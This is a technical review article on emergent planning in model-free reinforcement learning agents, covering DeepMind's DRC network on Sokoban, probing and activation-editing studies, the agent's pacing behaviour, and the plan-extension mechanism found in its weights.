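# Emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning agents: the evidence for learned internal search

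## What planning means for a model-free agent, and the first behavioural tests

Emergent planning is planning that appears in a system whose designers built no planning into it. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, researchers use the phrase for neural networks that learn by trial and error alone but seem to work out their moves in advance. The idea is older, but the present line of research began at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) published *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They trained a general-purpose network on puzzles and found that it behaved in several respects like a program that looks ahead. Most of the close study since then concerns one version of that network playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

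### Learning with and without a model

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It chooses according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than immediate ones.

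Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from experience. The DeepMind team used an actor-critic method, in which one network produces both the action probabilities (the actor) and an estimate of the reward still to come (the critic). After an action, the training program moves the network's weights θ in the direction

$$(g_t - v_\theta(h_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed so far, $a_t$ is the action it took, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the policy gave to that action, $v_\theta$ is the critic's estimate and $g_t$ is the reward that followed. The action becomes more likely in similar situations if more reward arrived than the critic estimated, and less likely if less arrived. The rule does not use a prediction of the next state or require the network to consider any action other than the one it took.

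Model-based methods add a model of the environment, a function that takes a state and an action and predicts what comes next. Programmers may supply the model, as they did when they gave DeepMind's AlphaZero the rules of chess, or the agent may learn it, as AlphaZero's successor MuZero does. A planning algorithm then tries actions in the model before the agent takes one in the environment. MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position and favours the moves whose continuations look best. Practising in a model reduces the real experience an agent needs, as *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, but any errors in the model carry over into the policy.

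The same survey repeats the textbook definition of planning as any method that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. By that definition, a model-free agent cannot plan, no matter how it behaves. The usual picture also separates model-free learning from planning. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) likens model-free learning to the fast, effortless "System 1" of psychology, and planning at the moment of decision to the slow, deliberate "System 2".

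This section concerns planning at the moment of decision. In background planning, by contrast, an agent uses a model only during training, to improve a policy that later runs without it. The textbook definition of a model-free agent describes what its designers put in, which leaves open what training might produce. If predicting the consequences of moves earns reward, a large enough network might in principle learn to predict them through trial and error. Before 2019, several groups had used model-free training on networks whose architecture copied the structure of a planning algorithm. Guez and colleagues then used model-free training on a network without that special architecture.

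### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right around a walled grid. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull boxes or push two at once. The level ends when every box is on a target.

Because the player cannot pull boxes, some mistakes are final. A box pushed into a corner that is not a target stays there, and the level can no longer be solved. A box that reaches the nearest target too early may also make the level unsolvable by blocking the only corridor to another target. The player sees the whole board and chance plays no part, so the difficulty lies almost entirely in thinking ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites Joseph Culberson's 1997 proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every Sokoban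 puzzle in a time that stays manageable as the puzzles grow. The proof concerns boards of unlimited size and does not directly apply to a small one, but it suggests why nobody has found a simple recipe for the game.

The DeepMind team generated its levels by computer and published them. Each is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, so the playable area is 8×8. The agent gains 10 for completing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for each box it takes off a target and 0.01 for every step. The limit is 120 steps per level.

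The levels come in three grades of difficulty. The unfiltered set, with 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels, comes straight from the generator. For the medium set, the team trained a small one-layer network, erasing its memory before every move, and kept only the levels that this network failed ten times in a row. A medium level is therefore one that a network fails when it can't carry its calculations from one move to the next. The hard set contains 3,332 medium levels that a stronger network, with three layers and a working memory, also failed ten times.

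### The DRC network

The network is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which means it keeps a memory between steps. At each step, learned gates control how much old memory it keeps, how much new information it adds and how much of the memory it passes to the rest of the network. An ordinary LSTM stores its memory as a flat list of numbers, while a convolutional LSTM stores it as a stack of grids called channels. Each layer of the DRC has 32 channels, and each channel has one number for every square of the board.

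The layer updates each square by applying small tables of weights, called kernels, to the 3×3 patch around it. It uses the same kernels on every square, so whatever the network learns about pushing a box in one part of the board applies everywhere else.

A DRC(D,N) has D of these layers, one on top of another, each with weights of its own. One pass through the stack is a tick, and the network makes N ticks before each move, with the same weights every time. Write $i_t$ for the encoded picture of the board at time t, $s_{t-1}$ for the memory of all the layers after the previous move, and f for one tick. Then

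$$s_t = \underbrace{f(f(\dots f(s_{t-1}, i_t)\dots, i_t), i_t)}_{N\ \text{times}}.$$

A final block of ordinary layers turns the result into action probabilities and a value estimate. DRC(3,3), the version that most later work examines, runs nine layers of computation in sequence for every move. The memory $s_t$ is the starting point for the next move, so a calculation that needs more than nine layers can in principle continue over later moves.

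A 3×3 kernel moves information only one square each time it is applied. To spread information faster, each layer also receives the mean and maximum of every channel over the whole board, and the first layer receives the last layer's output from the previous tick. Without these additions, the network learned more slowly or ended up performing slightly worse, but it still learned.

The DRC has no search tree or simulator, and no component built to compare options. Guez and colleagues describe its built-in assumptions as weak, which is fair compared with a network structured like a search tree. But the design still suits this game, because its memory is laid out like the board, which makes routes easy to represent. When the team replaced that memory with a flat LSTM memory, performance fell substantially.

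### Three standards of planning

If the textbook definition of planning excludes model-free agents from the start, testing whether they plan requires a different standard. The main studies of the DRC use three, which differ on what counts as planning.

Guez and colleagues judge whether an agent is planning by its behaviour alone. They ask the reader to imagine a deep network that has learned, from examples, to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. They think a definition should not deny that this network is planning because of how it works internally, and propose to look for the abilities that planning makes possible. An agent that plans should cope with new situations drawn from an enormous range, since it can work out answers it has not memorised. It should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are simpler than a table of good moves. It should also do better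 when it has more time to think.

Bush and colleagues define planning by the process behind an agent's actions. To count as planning, an agent must form plans, which are sequences of potential future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. This keeps most of the model-based definition but lets the agent predict consequences without a separate model. They note that neuroscientists define planning in much the same way, as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

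Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, complain that the DeepMind paper never defined planning precisely, and they distinguish having a plan from searching. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network has one if a simple statistical model can read the sequence from the network's activations and if changing those activations changes the sequence. To count as searching, a network must also generate several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value.

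Suppose a network marks out a route for a box, and when the route hits a wall, the network bends it around the wall. This looks like planning by Bush and colleagues' standard, because the network has formed a plan and improved it. Taufeeque and colleagues would say the network has a plan but is not searching, unless there were competing routes and something chose between them. The DeepMind standard requires only that the agent generalises and performs better with extra time. Much of the later disagreement about the DRC comes from these different standards. The distinction between having a plan and searching also matters for whether the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for options that score well on some objective.

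### The DeepMind tests of 2019

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with standard networks and with networks that had planning built into their design. The standard networks were a convolutional network (CNN), a much deeper convolutional network with shortcut connections (ResNet), and a flat LSTM. The planning networks were I2A, a value iteration network (VIN), and ATreeC. I2A simulates short futures with a learned model and passes the results to its policy. The VIN has layers that copy a classical algorithm for spreading the value of a goal outward, square by square. ATreeC builds a small tree of possible actions inside the network. The table gives the share of unfiltered test levels that each solved.

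| Network | Parameters | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2.0 million | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 52.6 million | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | 2.1 million | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 7.8 million | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | 2.2 million | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 3.3 million | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 0.06 million | 12% | 56% |

The networks with planning in their design did worse than plain convolutional ones, partly because of how the comparison was set up. The VIN is tiny and suits navigation, where it nearly matched the DRC (97% against 99% on a 32×32 maze-like grid). I2A had reached 90% in its original publication. The DeepMind team attributes its own lower figure to using a fixed set of training levels, which allowed over-fitting, and to training I2A's model alongside the policy instead of beforehand. Still, it was surprising in 2019 that a network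 could play Sokoban well without a built-in planner.

The DRC's 99% solve rate on the easy, unfiltered levels is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. A plain CNN with no memory reached 92%, and the small network that the team used to select the medium levels solved around 95% of the easy ones with its memory erased before each move. Most unfiltered levels evidently don't require computation that carries over from one move to the next. The networks differ far more in how fast they learn. After 20 million steps, the DRC solved 80% of levels and its nearest rival solved 25%.

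To test learning from little data, the team restricted the number of training levels and measured the generalization gap, the share of training levels solved minus the share of test levels solved. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and makes one tick. DRC(3,3) over-fitted less even though it has about 300,000 more parameters, and larger networks are usually expected to memorise more. It also does roughly three times as much computation per move, which may let it learn a procedure where the smaller network relies on memory. But the team found a similar advantage when it trained both networks to imitate an expert player, without any reinforcement learning, so the advantage seems to come at least as much from the architecture as from anything learned by trial and error.

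The networks were trained only on levels with four boxes. On boards of the same size with seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5%, and it still solved more than 90% of levels, while DRC(1,1)'s performance fell by 18.5%. The original I2A paper reported a 34% drop in the same situation.

The best-known test measured whether extra thinking time helps. At the start of each level, the team replaced the trained networks' first actions with up to ten "no-ops", actions that do nothing, so the board stayed the same while the network went on computing. No network had met these thinking steps in training. On the medium levels, they raised the success of the DRC networks by about 5%, averaged over five networks that each played the same 5,000 levels. A fully connected LSTM showed no such gain. Later groups have reproduced the effect and found that the trained agent sometimes paces in circles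 before its first push, apparently to gain time to compute.

The DRC's improvement after seeing the same board ten more times is the hardest of the results to explain without planning. A network that simply matched the board to a stored response would not benefit from the repetition. The LSTM is a poor control, though, because its memory is laid out differently and it was a much weaker player to begin with. Its failure to improve is therefore little help in identifying which feature of the DRC produced the gain.

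Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) have since made a cleaner comparison in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They trained two versions of a DRC-like network that makes a single pass per move, one that carries its memory to the next move and one that does not, with about equal computation per move. On the smallest budget, the version with memory performed best with four layers, while the version without it needed eight and still earned clearly less reward. Memory also helped at the larger budgets. The game shows the whole board at every step, so the network needs to remember little about the past, except perhaps where it has already gone in circles. Memory therefore most likely helps by carrying unfinished computation over to the next move.

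Explicit search kept one advantage in 2019, which was that it could solve more of the hard levels. The best DRC, a nine-layer version, solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of testing. A tree search that used the small DRC(1,1) to suggest moves solved 94%, but took ten hours.

Guez and colleagues concluded that the network had learned an algorithm for approximate planning, which it runs a little at a time over many steps. Their results fit that account, but they also fit another, which Bush and colleagues raise as the open question, that the network may have learned a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. It might have learned not to push a box along a wall with no target on it, to clear a doorway before filling the room behind it, and a few thousand similar rules. Such rules would carry over to new layouts because the kernels apply the same weights on every square, and to seven-box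 levels because these contain much the same local situations as four-box ones. Heuristics could also explain why thinking time helps. Information spreads across the board largely one square at a time, so extra ticks would let a distant wall or target affect the choice of the next move, without the network ever representing the moves after that.

The two accounts hardly differ by a strictly behavioural standard, and the imitation argument was meant to show that they need not. A network that has planned a route for every box before its first push could solve exactly the same levels as one that has only a well-informed preference for the next step, so the number of levels solved cannot distinguish them. The difference matters for predicting what the network will do on a board unlike those in the tests, or for knowing what it is about to do.

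## Reading and changing the plan in the network's activations

A network that plans a route before it moves might hold that route in its activations. Two groups looked for such routes in DRC(3,3) networks they had trained themselves. Bush and colleagues designed the basic method. Taufeeque and colleagues, at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California, adapted it to harder levels and edited the activations more precisely. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both projects, so any agreement between them is not fully independent.

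### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished network. Let $g$ be the list of activations at one place in the network. For each possible answer $k$, the probe has a list of weights $w_k$ of the same length, and it computes a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g.$$

The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Because it can only add up weighted activations, it can do little computation of its own. If it succeeds, the activations probably already contained the information in an easily readable form.

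Plain accuracy is a poor measure of success in Sokoban. No box will ever again leave most squares of the board, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Both groups therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the possible answers, so rare answers count as much as common ones.

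A probe with a high F1 score may still be reading a by-product of the network's calculations that has no effect on the agent's moves. Similarly, you could estimate a car's speed from its engine noise, but muffling the noise would not slow the car down. To check that the network uses what the probe reads, researchers edit the activations so that the probe's output changes, then see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

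### A map of future moves

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would plan square by square, because its memory has the same layout as the board. They defined two concepts, each of which gives every square a label. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if the event will not happen again in that level. Because the labels depend on what the agent does later, the team could label the steps of a level only after the agent had finished it.

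Their main probes are called 1×1 probes because each takes as input only the 32 activations that a layer holds for a single square. With five possible classes, that makes 160 weights per probe. The team also trained baseline probes on the raw contents of the board, and tried both kinds with a 3×3 patch of squares as input. The table gives macro F1 on unseen levels, using the network's best layer.

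| Concept | Squares the probe sees | Network activations | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 86% | 23% |
| Agent approach direction | 3×3 | 90% | 46% |
| Box push direction | 1 | 93% | 25% |
| Box push direction | 3×3 | 95% | 52% |

Letting the probes read more squares helps the baseline a great deal and the network's probes very little, which suggests that the network stores what will happen on a square at that square. The baseline is easy to beat, though, because a probe that reads one square of the raw board has no information about where the nearest box is, while the network's activations at that square already combine information from all over the board. The gap between the network's probes and the baseline shows that the network has computed a good deal about where things will go, but the probes alone can't show that it uses the result.

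The team also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list, with one entry for each of the next ten moves. Probes for these entries took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many weights, but they did only slightly better than the baseline. The plan seems instead to be a map of arrows on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such a map does not give the order in which the agent will move the boxes.

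When the arrows are drawn on the board, they usually join into routes that link each box to a target. Some arrows are missing or wrong, mostly those for the agent's own walking between pushes. To see how the maps develop, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. After each tick, they compared the decoded map with what the agent went on to do. The match improved over the 15 ticks in all three layers. Routes grew outward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once.

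Tests on handmade levels link this growth to the agent's choices. The agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. There are 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths: 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. To solve at least half of the levels at each length, the agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps, respectively. In the examples with the longest corridor, the agent's decoded path grew back from the far end until it reached the entrance, and then the planned first push changed. Rules of thumb might also need more time when a box is further away, but it is harder to see why they would produce a route that can be decoded as it forms.

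The decoded maps also change when a route will not work. In one level, the map first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way, and within a few ticks showed a longer route instead. In other levels, the map first showed two boxes going to the same target, then showed one of them redirected. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the route on the map changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the map changed in some levels but not in others.

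Bush and colleagues take these changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, which their definition of planning requires. However, the examples come from levels chosen to make the effect visible, and they do not report how often such corrections happen. The agent also replaces a bad route with a better one in these examples, which it could do without comparing two complete routes.

### Steering the agent by editing the map

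To test whether the map guides behaviour, Bush and colleagues used the probes' own weights as tools. If $w_k$ is the list of weights for the answer "left", adding it to the activations at a square should make the network represent "left" there:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

They designed two sets of 200 levels, making each set by rotating and reflecting 25 original levels. In one set the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and in the other it can push a box to its target by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter option. They added the "never" weights to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent, or the box, had set off along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

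| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, though their success rate varied widely between sets of random weights. This is probably because each level has only two sensible solutions, so almost any edit that steers the agent off the short one may send it along the long one. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random edits there almost never worked, and the box result in layer 1 is the weakest.

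Leaving out the "never" marks reduced success, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. So the very high success rates for the agent's path depended heavily on closing off the short path, and drawing a first arrow on the long path achieves less by itself.

A further experiment used the edits to improve the agent's play. The team took 200 levels like the corridor puzzles above, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. In one version, they added a single arrow at the corridor entrance, marking that the agent would later step in. With suitable edits to the second layer, the agent pushed the box out of the way first and solved most of these levels. The arrow marked a later move but changed an earlier one, as one would expect if the network uses the map to plan. Simply damaging the network would be unlikely to make it solve levels that it otherwise fails.

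The maps also appear in training at about the same time as the benefit from extra thinking steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved with five thinking steps than without them. Copies with more readable maps gained more from the thinking steps. However, many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

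### Predictions and edits on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the hard set, where greedy play fails. This is a tougher test than levels with two obvious solutions. Each probe's input was the activations of all three layers at a square. The probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, in a game limited to 120 steps. Walls often leave a box only one workable route, so some of this accuracy may come from the puzzles' layout.

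The team also made a more careful edit. Let $h$ be the activations and $p$ the probe's weights for the desired direction. The edit is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h).$$

The intervention leaves the activations unchanged if the score is already high enough. The team also set the scores for the other answers to zero, then checked whether the agent's next action changed as intended. The "average" column below includes every attempted change of direction. In the "best case" column, a situation is a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without immediately making the level unsolvable.

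| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the agent will move from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The third row shows why probe results should be tested by intervention. Probes can read the next box about as well as the agent's direction, but editing the network's representation of the next box changed the agent's behaviour only about one time in twenty.

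The best-case figure for box directions is generous because it allows three attempts. The team introduced it because the agent mostly ignored edits that would have trapped a box, for instance against a wall the box would later have to leave. They edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the map still showed the old route and may have overridden the change. When they stopped editing, the agent usually found and followed a better plan.

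Edits to the agent's own path worked over 90% of the time for Bush and colleagues but rarely for Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI, though the experiments differed. In Bush's levels, the agent could walk freely along either of two open paths, and the edits covered a whole path at every step. The FAR.AI team tried to change single actions in hard levels, many of them pushes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the channels that hold the plan, found that the agent's planned directions affect its actions only when it is not pushing a box. It also found that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which would weaken any edit based on them. In a simple level with two equally good paths, the FAR.AI team could also steer the agent by editing its own planned directions. The results fit a network that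 mainly plans where the boxes will go and then works out how the agent must walk to push them there.

### Thinking time and pacing

The FAR.AI team also repeated the 2019 thinking-time test. Six thinking steps at the start raised the share of medium levels that the agent solved by 4.7 percentage points. This was a net gain, since the agent solved an additional 6.9% of the levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved without the extra steps. Performance declined slightly with more than 16 steps.

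Probes showed that the planned box routes became longer and more accurate during thinking steps. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra time to think, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without that time. Thinking time seems to help mainly by letting the plan develop before the agent makes a push it cannot undo.

The agent also seems to gain such time for itself by sometimes pacing, which means walking in a cycle back to where it started without touching a box. Pacing changes nothing on the board and reduces the agent's reward at every step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) first described it from behaviour alone in *Pacing Outside the Box*. The fuller study found 13,702 cycles in the medium levels after merging overlapping ones. Most began within the first five steps, when a mistaken push can do the most harm.

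If pacing gives the network time to plan, its plans should be poor when a cycle starts and improve quickly during it. Taufeeque and colleagues compared each step in a cycle with a step at the same point of another level where the agent was not in a cycle. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the comparison steps. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step inside cycles and 0.60 outside. The comparison controls for how far into the level the agent is but not for how good its plan is, and a poor plan has more room to improve, which could explain part of the faster improvement inside cycles.

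Two interventions on behaviour are more persuasive. When the team gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In the other intervention, when the agent was about to walk a cycle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as it had after walking the cycle for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution in the easy training set, so the walking itself evidently mattered little in those levels.

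The original network could not choose to stand still, so the team retrained it for 800 million steps with a no-op action added. Each move carried a reward penalty of 0.1, and the no-op penalty ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 depending on the version. The agent stood still more often when the no-op penalty was lower. The total number of steps it spent in cycles, including no-ops, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. This is what one would expect if the cycles serve only to gain time and the agent gains it through whichever action has the smallest penalty.

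The evidence does not cover every cycle. The rates of improvement inside and outside cycles overlap considerably, about a quarter of early cycles persist when the agent is given thinking steps, and some remain even when no-ops carry little penalty. The team accepts that a minority are probably accidental. A probe they trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, against 13% for always answering yes, so the network does not seem to clearly represent that it is pacing. Training could still have favoured pacing, since an agent whose plan is not yet settled may simply wander, and training would preserve the wandering if it led to fewer ruined levels.

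### Other networks and Mini PacMan

The FAR.AI team found weaker forms of the same behaviour in the one-layer DRC(1,1). A probe for its box directions reached an F1 score of 72%, but did worse on distant moves. The map still improved with thinking steps. The smaller network also paced in cycles, but extra thinking steps removed only about 60% of them, which suggests that more of them were accidental than in the larger network.

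A ResNet has no memory between moves, so it is a stronger test of whether plans depend on the DRC's design. Taufeeque and colleagues read future box directions from all the layers of their ResNet together with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the figure for the DRC. The map of these directions did not improve from one move to the next, because the network computes it afresh each time. In Bush's preliminary work on another ResNet, the maps of box directions became more accurate up to about the tenth layer, and the maps for the agent up to about the sixteenth. Edits to the first layer successfully steered the network. Recurrence therefore seems unnecessary for forming a plan, though it lets a network keep improving a plan across moves.

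Evidence from outside Sokoban is much more limited. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Their original probes for the agent's path found little. Probes limited to the next 16 steps did better, and the decoded squares often formed paths towards a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat. The team could not tell whether the network stored directions or only the squares it would visit, and suspected that their labels merely correlated with whatever it was using to plan.

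## The planning procedure in the network's weights

Probes can show that the DRC holds a map of future moves, but not how the network computes it, so the FAR.AI group turned to the trained weights. They studied the same DRC(3,3) that the group had trained for its 2024 probing study. Taufeeque and colleagues posted a first version of the results in June 2025 as *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) and published them at a machine learning conference in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

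### Path channels

The team watched each of the network's 96 channels during play, guessed what the channel represented and tested the guess. They also edited some groups of channels at 10,000 recorded moves to make the agent take a different action they had chosen. The last column of the table gives the share of moves at which the agent took that action.

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation on a square indicates | Edits that worked |
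|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave the square in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave the square in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions | – |
| Next action, agent's square | 4 | The agent is about to move in the channel's direction | 98.9% |
| Next action, whole board | 4 | The same, copied to every square | 99.7% |
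| Entities | 8 | A target, or sometimes a box or the agent | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown | – |

The path channels are the 59 channels for box movement, agent movement and combined paths. To test whether they carry the plan from one move to the next, the team replaced their contents with what the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could then pass on the results of that computation but nothing older.

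This cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. The team also tried a random 37 of the path channels, because there are more of them than other channels, and this still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the memory that matters is evidently in the path channels, though the 10.5% drop means the others contribute too.

Edits to the box-movement channels worked slightly more often than edits based on the 2024 probe for box directions (86.3% against 82.5%). The margins of error overlap, and the probe's figure comes from the earlier study's hard levels, so this is not much of an improvement. The difference is much larger for the agent's own moves (53.2% against 20.7%). The 53.2% figure includes moves in which the agent was pushing a box, when the agent-movement channels have no effect.

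The network has separate channels for moves within about the next 10 steps and for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps away, so it can represent two boxes leaving the same square in different directions, which a single map of arrows can't. If one box will leave a square to the right and another will later leave it downwards, the network stores the later move in a long-term "down" channel, while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel on that square. After the first push, the "right" activation disappears, the suppression ends and the "down" move transfers to the short-term channel. The network therefore stores a rough order of events, which the probes' arrows did not show.

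### From the board to a route

At every tick, each layer computes four grids of numbers, called gates, and combines them into its new state. One of them, the output gate, is

$$o_d^n = \tanh\left(W_e * e_t + W_1 * h_{d-1}^n + W_2 * h_d^{n-1} + b\right).$$

Here $h_d^n$ is the state of layer $d$ after tick $n$, and $e_t$ is the encoded picture of the board. The state contains the channels in the table. The star denotes convolution, which applies a kernel around every square, and $b$ is a constant. The kernels $W_e$ act on the encoded board, $W_1$ on the state of the layer below, and $W_2$ on the layer's own state from the previous tick. The other gates have the same form. Roughly, $W_e$ starts routes and helps to stop them, while $W_1$ and $W_2$ extend routes and choose between them.

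The team's main example is a level with one box, one target and two equally good routes. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down.

The network starts with short path segments at the boxes and the targets. The encoder has no nonlinear steps, so the team could merge its kernels with those of a gate into a single 9×9 kernel that maps the colours on the board directly to a channel. In the "down" channels, these merged kernels typically activate squares below a box, where a downward push would take it, and squares above a target, from which a downward push would move a box onto the target. By the second tick, both routes are faintly visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square.

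Plan-extension kernels then lengthen the segments by one square per convolution. In a "down" channel, a forward kernel passes activation from each square to the one below, where a box lands when pushed down and where the agent may be able to push it down again. A backward kernel passes activation to the square above, from which the box could have come. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so that a downward segment can continue to the right. Turn kernels have smaller weights than forward and backward kernels, so a route usually goes straight until something stops it. Because all three layers hold copies of the plan, a segment can grow by several squares within one move.

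These kernels explain why Bush and colleagues saw routes growing from boxes and targets at once. That pattern is apparently easy to miss from activations alone. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans, without showing them the earlier results. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung listed from Bush's paper, but they did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

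The clear forward and backward patterns appear in the average of the kernels that connect channels of the same direction. Most of the individual kernels that link one "down" channel to another do not show the ideal pattern, so the procedure describes the combined effect of many irregular connections.

On their own, the extension kernels would continue a route past the target or into a wall. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative values at targets, at walls and next to boxes, which cancel the activation that spreads to those squares.

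The network must then select one direction for the box. It does this through a winner-takes-all mechanism, in which kernels between the short-term channels make each direction strengthen itself and weaken the others on the same square, so a small lead quickly grows. In the example, "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie. "Down" has won on the box's square by the sixth tick, at the end of the second move, while other parts of the route are still growing. When the team set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so a plan for a later push can remain on the same square.

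Other kernels turn the box's route into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so one kernel copies the "down" activations for the box into an agent channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels also have extension kernels, which find the agent's path to the box. Other channels pick out the move planned for the agent's current square and spread it across the board for the final block to read. After the agent moves, the new picture of the board adds activation of the opposite sign where the last move was stored, which deletes that move from the plan.

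### Backtracking

The same extension kernels can also undo a route. In a 20×20 level that the team built to show this, a segment grows backwards from the target to a junction. It could turn there, but it continues straight up because the straight kernels are stronger. Further on it meets a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall.

The wall produces a strong negative activation at the end of the failed route. Because the route grew backwards from the target, the forward kernels carry this activation back along it towards the junction. The "straight up" option weakens, the alternative becomes active, and the new segment joins the one growing from the box. When the team forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network kept the failed route, and its plan went straight through the wall.

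To test the mechanism more widely, the team searched 512 levels for cases where a square's planned move lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square had become negative. They then made the neighbour positive, which should preserve the planned move if the negative value had caused the loss. The move survived in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The team explains the lower rate by saying that negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions and from rules that keep boxes out of dead ends. This is plausible, but they did not separate out those cases to check.

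The test covers one step of the process, in which a negative value on one square weakens the plan on the next. It does not measure how often the network abandons a whole route and finds a better one. The evidence for such route changes is still the 20×20 level and the examples Bush and colleagues saw in their decoded maps.

### Is it search?

Under the definition Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024, a network searches only if it chooses among competing plans by their predicted value. They concluded at the time, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. They had seen it replace one plan with another, but had not found it holding two plans at once or any mechanism for choosing between them.

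The study of the weights found that in the two-route level, competing segments are active at the same time, and that removing particular kernels stops the network from choosing between them. The backtracking example shows how the network discards a route that fails. The extension kernels also predict where a push will take a box, which is part of what a transition model does in a conventional search program.

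The DRC differs most from such a program in that it plans for each box separately and does not represent a future board as a whole. A conventional Sokoban solver represents the whole board after each imagined push. In the DRC, the boxes' routes affect one another only through the activations on shared or neighbouring squares. This may be why it sometimes fails when boxes compete, as in a level from the 2024 study where the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target.

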